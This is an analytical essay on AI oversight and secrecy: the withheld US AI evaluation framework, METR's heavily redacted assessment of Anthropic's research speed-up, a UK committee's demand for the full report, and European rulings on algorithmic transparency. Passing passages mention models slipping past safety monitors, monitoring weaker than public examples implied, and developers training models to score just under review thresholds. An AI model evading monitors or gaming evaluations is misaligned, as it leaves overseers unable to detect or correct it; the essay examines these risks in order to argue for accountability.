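Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government sent 132 pages that month. The AI commentator Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that these pages revealed the framework "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement with the group in September.

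Its reasons came in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and said that it could not separate out any part for release:

- For the seven-page framework, it cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.
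- For a draft executive order, which it identified as the record covering the framework's legal authority, it cited only the confidentiality of advice and deliberation.
- For 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, it cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, because officials had drawn the names from confidential customer lists.

The case for withholding the partners' names is fairly strong, because companies have an interest in keeping their customers private and the names would show a thief who wanted an unreleased model whom to attack. The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, so the government now treats at least part of the document as classified, although an official who defended withholding it in August described it as unclassified. Confirming that the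 framework excludes open models also seems unlikely to damage national security. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details of the tests should stay classified. But she points out that the government has for decades published export-control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, she would have the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the time limit, the possible outcomes and the criteria for choosing partners. It would also publish yearly statistics and promptly tell the public when a review led to a restriction.

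If a threshold is published, a developer might train a model to score just below it. Keeping it from the public does little to prevent this, because officials have briefed the developers who have a reason to do it. De Mooy's broad categories would also give developers much less to aim at than an exact score.

Companies outside the process may not volunteer for a review they know so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warn that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked for the framework to be published.

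People have a stronger claim to see the framework's rules if it is not really voluntary. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The centre concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it worries that an administration could secretly favour one company or political party in granting early access. It wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review.

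So far Deeks's surrogates have had limited success. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October two Democratic senators were still asking officials about industry's influence on the framework. Allies face uncertainty too. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

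### When the overseers lose their posts

A surrogate must be able to keep working when it disagrees with the people it oversees. Deeks suggests the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a possible model for an expert board on AI. It has five seats and access to classified information, and it needs three members to act formally. In January 2025 the White House dismissed its three Democratic members, which left only one member because another seat was already vacant. Two of them sued, and a federal judge ruled in their favour that May, but an appeals court later sided with the president. The board had just begun to examine AI. Patel mentions its report on facial recognition at airports, and thinks it would need a much wider remit and more resources to check national security AI as a whole.

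In the same week, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge found that the dismissals had broken the law, but declined to reinstate the inspectors because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

Their offices kept working after the dismissals. In December 2025 the Defense Department's acting inspector general reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of a planned strike over the messaging app Signal, and that this could have endangered American pilots. But the dismissals showed every successor that the job was insecure, which weakens proposals that depend on inspectors, including De Mooy's suggestion that officials who fail to report on the testing framework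 should have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

Hegseth had also roughly halved the staff of the office that independently tests weapons. A committee overseeing the targeting tool would rely on offices like that for test results. If nobody independent runs the tests, the committee would see only the military's own account, even with clearance.

Canada gives its overseers more protection. Members of its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency hold office "during good behaviour" for up to five years, so a government cannot remove them just because it dislikes their findings. By law the agency can see almost any information held by the bodies it reviews, apart from cabinet secrets. It has used this access to examine how Canada's border agency selects air passengers for closer inspection, partly with software that compares their details with risk scenarios. The reviewers found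 that the border agency had not always shown why its indicators pointed to a real threat, which created a risk of discrimination. Their redacted report told the public about this weakness without listing the indicators to avoid. But the review agency can only recommend changes, and it relies on ministers and Parliament to make the border agency act on them.

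## What does the public lose when only overseers see the evidence?

Canada's review agency could keep its list of indicators secret and still tell the public what was wrong with passenger screening. METR had a harder time doing the same at Anthropic in autumn 2026 because most of its best evidence had to stay inside the company.

### METR's November assessment

METR wanted to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models help build their successors, a company could move to a new generation before outsiders have assessed the previous one. From August to October, METR studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It published its findings on 5 November.

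According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Both figures are very uncertain, and they apply to tasks with clear instructions and checkable results.

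METR could share these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had trouble even describing some of the redactions without revealing what had been removed.

Readers can still check part of the argument. METR published an analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader could conclude that the pace of progress has barely changed or nearly tripled. METR had seen far more evidence than the public, but this apparently did little to narrow its estimate, since it still would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

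The evidence that METR saw but could not describe probably mattered more for explaining the speed and predicting what comes next. It included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing), details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis, which Mowshowitz regrets, so outsiders who doubt the finding have little to examine.

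Anthropic did let METR publish scores for some unreleased models. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal scores made that argument untenable and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. So even specialists may have underestimated the speed-up while the internal scores were secret.

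AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and attributed this to METR, an independent monitoring group. Most people saw only the headline, so they have to trust METR completely.

### A speed-up just below 2

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in that version. It thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

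The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

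Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since its central estimate was below 2. But a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97, and would not have learned that the company was unsure whether the factor had reached 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would not have shown a rival how to do anything, so commercial secrecy was no reason to avoid it. The public learned of the problem more than two months later, when an outsider who had read both versions pointed it out.

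Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted text. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company had written that week, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra could dispute the company's statement only because METR had published some of its figures along with its verdict.

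### Parliament's request for the full text

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR safety report. Byrne gave the company a week to supply it or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White gave this as the only reason for all the redactions, but accepted that they make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

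Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that this did not stop Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, and the request was still open on 5 December.

His second letter uses the operators' own argument against Anthropic. Companies that resist publication usually offer controlled disclosure instead, and a parliamentary committee is an obvious recipient. White's reason justifies keeping the report from rivals but not from MPs. Anthropic could make three arguments that White's letter did not: that a committee is more likely than METR to leak, that MPs might want to quote what they read, and that other parliaments would then ask for copies too.

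METR is also a poor substitute for the committee. Anthropic agreed to give METR access, and METR can publish an opinion. But a committee can question ministers and company executives in public and recommend changes in the law, and voters can remove its members. If only METR sees the evidence, the people who would have to act on it know no more about it than any newspaper reader.

The committee may not be able to compel disclosure, because the formal power of Commons committees to call for papers is hard to enforce against an American company that keeps its records in the United States. The US Congress is better placed to do so, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

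### Weaker monitoring than the public could see

METR's October review of the same August report covered the danger from misaligned models. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older, narrower terms and read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

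The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Withholding evidence can make a company look better as well as leave readers less certain. Suppose a company has ten records of its monitor at work, and the monitor caught the model's misbehaviour in seven. If the company publishes six of the successes and one failure, readers will see a success rate of 86% when the true rate is 70%. If it also says that three records are missing, readers can work out that the true rate is between 60% and 90%, but not whether the missing records would raise or lower their estimate. A reviewer who has read all ten can tell them that the missing records would lower it, without revealing how the monitor failed.

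### Secrets that help attackers and secrets that help rivals

Anthropic has a plausible security reason for withholding examples of failed monitoring. A detailed account of how a model got past a monitor could help another model or a dishonest employee do the same until the company fixes the flaw, though it would be much less useful to a competitor. Anthropic had already said that it left details of some monitoring weaknesses out of the August report to keep them out of training data, and the examples that METR read may be among those details.

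This reason does not apply to the general lesson. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a company's monitoring is somewhat weaker than its published examples imply, so Anthropic could have said so itself.

The material redacted in November, by contrast, could be useful to competitors. An estimate of algorithmic progress would show them how much they might gain from better methods, and an account of bottlenecks would show them where to spend their money. Forecasts would also interest investors. Judging by the published descriptions, none of the redacted material would obviously help a hacker or a model trying to evade its monitors.

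The material was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic said, but the company can also make a safety argument for withholding it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier". If AI is already advancing too fast, information that helps every laboratory go faster is dangerous in itself. This is a good reason to hide a training method, but a weaker one to hide how fast methods are improving, which the company could give as a range, or what it thinks might slow that progress. Byrne, however, wrote that Anthropic's explanation reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

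METR had judged Anthropic's redactions mostly justified in its reviews of earlier reports, but Brinsa notes that this time it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

### METR's rule on redactions

To let readers know how much they are missing, METR keeps the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. For the November assessment, it also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

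A reader can use this to decide which findings to trust on the published evidence and which to take on METR's word. The rule would be more useful if evaluators also had to state whether the missing evidence makes the danger look greater or smaller. Jurkovic and colleagues did this for monitoring, and such a statement may be the most useful thing an evaluator can publish about evidence it withholds.

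The rule covers only evidence that METR has seen. Partway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR mentioned it.

An evaluator also has reasons to go easy on the companies it evaluates. Bot Mutiny reports METR's acknowledgement that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked the person's work. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but a reader who learns that an evaluator might be biased would normally look at the evidence, and most of the best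 evidence is missing here.

### Cotra's case for evidence transparency

Six weeks before the November assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She calls this evidence transparency. She thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" AI companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to verify and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She therefore thinks evaluators should work as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and letting others examine it.

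She gives three arguments:

1. **Companies would learn from each other.** Before the industry can agree on safety standards, each company has to know what the others do in enough detail to try it. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share such details privately, so they mainly learn from what others publish. Researchers at AI companies already read their rivals' risk reports for ideas about monitoring and alignment training, but rarely find enough detail.
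2. **Outside scientists could take part.** They would suffer if humanity lost control of AI, but they have less to gain from fast progress than company employees do. With them in the room, Cotra expects standards that trade safety against speed very differently.
3. **Readers could judge the evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well. Published evidence and methods make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

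Cotra concedes that evaluators cannot publish everything, because some redactions are necessary to protect intellectual property and evaluators have limited time. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it explained its methods but did not share its prompts or code. Readers must also trust that evaluators are not lying, but Cotra does not want them to have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions as well.

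The November assessment required that kind of trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa reports that METR's team was not unanimous. A second group of scientists would have been most useful for interpreting that evidence.

Anthropic replies that it shares evidence with evaluators so that somebody independent can assess it without giving it to competitors. White told the committee that the company had given METR access for this purpose. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, made the same argument in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes from AP. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

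Cotra wants companies to learn from each other, and Anthropic wants to prevent that. Both can be right if they mean different kinds of information, since a company could explain how it monitors its models without revealing how it trains them faster. This works for much of the evidence about safety practices, although disclosing unrepaired weaknesses could create security risks. It fails when the danger is the speed of research, because the evidence that best reveals the risk may also be what a rival most wants. In that case, some controlled disclosure seems unavoidable, and the dispute is about how many independent readers should see the evidence and who chooses them.

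### Operators as agents of the public

Anthropic decided what METR could publish, and it stood to gain commercially from keeping the evidence secret. Cofone and Strandburg's 2026 article examines this kind of conflict, which economists call a principal-agent problem, in automated decisions about people. A principal, such as a homeowner, relies on an agent, such as a builder, who knows more about the work and may profit from doing it badly. The article argues that those who run decision systems are, to varying degrees, agents of the public, and that this can be true of private companies as well as government departments.

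An agent that has done poor work benefits from secrecy. Suppose a benefits office buys a cheap fraud-detection model that often delays honest claims. The office saves money, while claimants suffer from the delays. If the office refuses to reveal how the model works, it may be protecting the model from fraudsters, hiding a bad purchase, or both. Outsiders can't tell which, because in every case the office would say that disclosure would help people game the model.

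Cofone and Strandburg conclude that operators should not have the final say on what to disclose, since they will consider harm to themselves as well as harm to society. They also conclude that disclosure can be worthwhile even when the fear of gaming is genuine, because it is one of the main ways for the public to discover that those acting on its behalf are doing a bad job. Their definition of gaming does not include using information about a system to avoid an unjustified refusal. Secrecy prevents this as well as fraud, and an operator that counts only the fraud it has prevented will overlook the loss to people who could have avoided such refusals.

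Under this proposal, a lopsided error profile would then create a rebuttable presumption in favour of more disclosure, so a court or regulator would assume that the operator should disclose more unless the operator proved otherwise. Even an operator with a good case for secrecy would ordinarily have to describe its training data and main design choices.

Under the presumption, the DWP would have had to justify its advances model's higher referral rate for non-UK nationals or reveal more. British law already puts the burden on the authority in principle, but the department still won Hurfurt's case partly on common sense. A presumption would change little unless judges also demanded better proof.

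The test is hard to apply to a company like Anthropic. Research acceleration does not produce wrong decisions about identifiable groups, so there is no table of errors to trigger the presumption. The reasoning still applies, because the company redacts evidence that its own rivals, investors and regulators would read. A comparable rule might presume that a company must show its evidence to a public body whenever its own estimate comes close to a safety threshold, such as an estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2.

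### Talbert's answer to weak enforcement

Some people think the best reason to publish a system's criteria is that when regulators fail, individuals could bring the cases they neglect. Talbert argues in The Regulatory Review that publication would not strengthen enforcement, only shift it to people who are not accountable for the results. He would instead give auditors the power to inspect companies' models, require operators to report significant disparities to regulators, and give people better ways to challenge decisions. He accepts that showing a system to a regulator achieves nothing if the regulator can't understand it.

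Byrne's committee partly bears him out. Its members knew through publicity that evidence was missing, and roughly what kind, but they could not get it because publicity gave them no power to compel disclosure.

However, they would not have known to ask if METR had reported only to a regulator. Someone outside has to notice when an overseer is too lenient, and they need some of the evidence to do that. Talbert would have operators report disparities to regulators and not to the public, which withholds more than his argument requires. He worries that people who learn the criteria will adapt to them, but a table of error rates doesn't include the criteria.

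He also wants people to have stronger rights to challenge decisions, but concedes that secrecy makes those rights harder to use. European courts have had to work out how much a person needs to know.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies could combine up to 17 categories of data about people in a chosen area, including their work, debts, housing and education. A risk model then picked out people worth investigating. The government kept the model and its indicators secret because people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. The law did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

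Civil rights groups sued, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour in February 2020. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had not given even the judges enough verifiable information to test its account of what SyRI was and how it worked. Critics feared that the system discriminated, because the authorities had used it in poorer districts. Without seeing the indicators, the judges could not tell whether the government had addressed that risk.

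The court held that the SyRI legislation was too opaque and too hard to check to satisfy Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It declared the legislation not binding, and the government did not appeal.

The judges did not order the government to publish the risk model. Their reasoning seems to allow a fraud system with secret indicators, as long as the law contains enough safeguards for somebody independent to check the system and for people to defend themselves. In Hurfurt's case the tribunal at least read the passages that he could not, whereas the Dutch government had asked its court to trust a system that nobody outside the administration could examine.

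### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached this result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the agency told her little and cited trade secrecy.

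In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. The formula alone would not be enough, because few people could use it. The court suggested that the agency might instead tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a customer that she would have passed if her last missed payment had been two years earlier.

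The Court of Justice also ruled that if a company believes the explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that a country may not decide the outcome in advance.

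In this form of controlled disclosure, the overseer reads everything and decides what the person concerned should learn, and the company cannot close the matter on its own. In Anthropic's case nobody has this power, so White could refuse the committee without having to convince a neutral reader that the redactions were necessary.

Explanations of this kind can still reveal a rule if enough people compare them. Suppose a lender adds up six factors, each with its own weight, and accepts applicants above a fixed total. Each explanation that states exactly what would have changed a refusal gives one point on the boundary between acceptance and refusal. Six sufficiently different points are enough to calculate the whole boundary. The lender can make this harder by rounding its answers or giving ranges. Lenders also lose little if applicants respond to the explanations by paying their debts on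 time.

Fraud detection is a harder case. In the hypothetical benefits check, the honest explanation would be that staff would not have delayed the payment if the account had been 30 days old. A gang could use this immediately. The GDPR lets countries restrict the right of access by law where necessary and proportionate to prevent crime or protect social security. Under such a law, a benefits office could give a vaguer answer, such as that the delay concerned the account and not the claimant's identity or income. An honest claimant could respond by sending bank records, while a fraudster would still have to guess what about the account had caused the delay.

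People who ask the DWP for an advance are not guaranteed even that much. Neither judgment binds British courts, and the EU ruling concerns automated decisions, whereas a member of staff decides these requests. If a claimant's payment is held up, that person would not know whether the model picked the case, because the department does not tell its staff.
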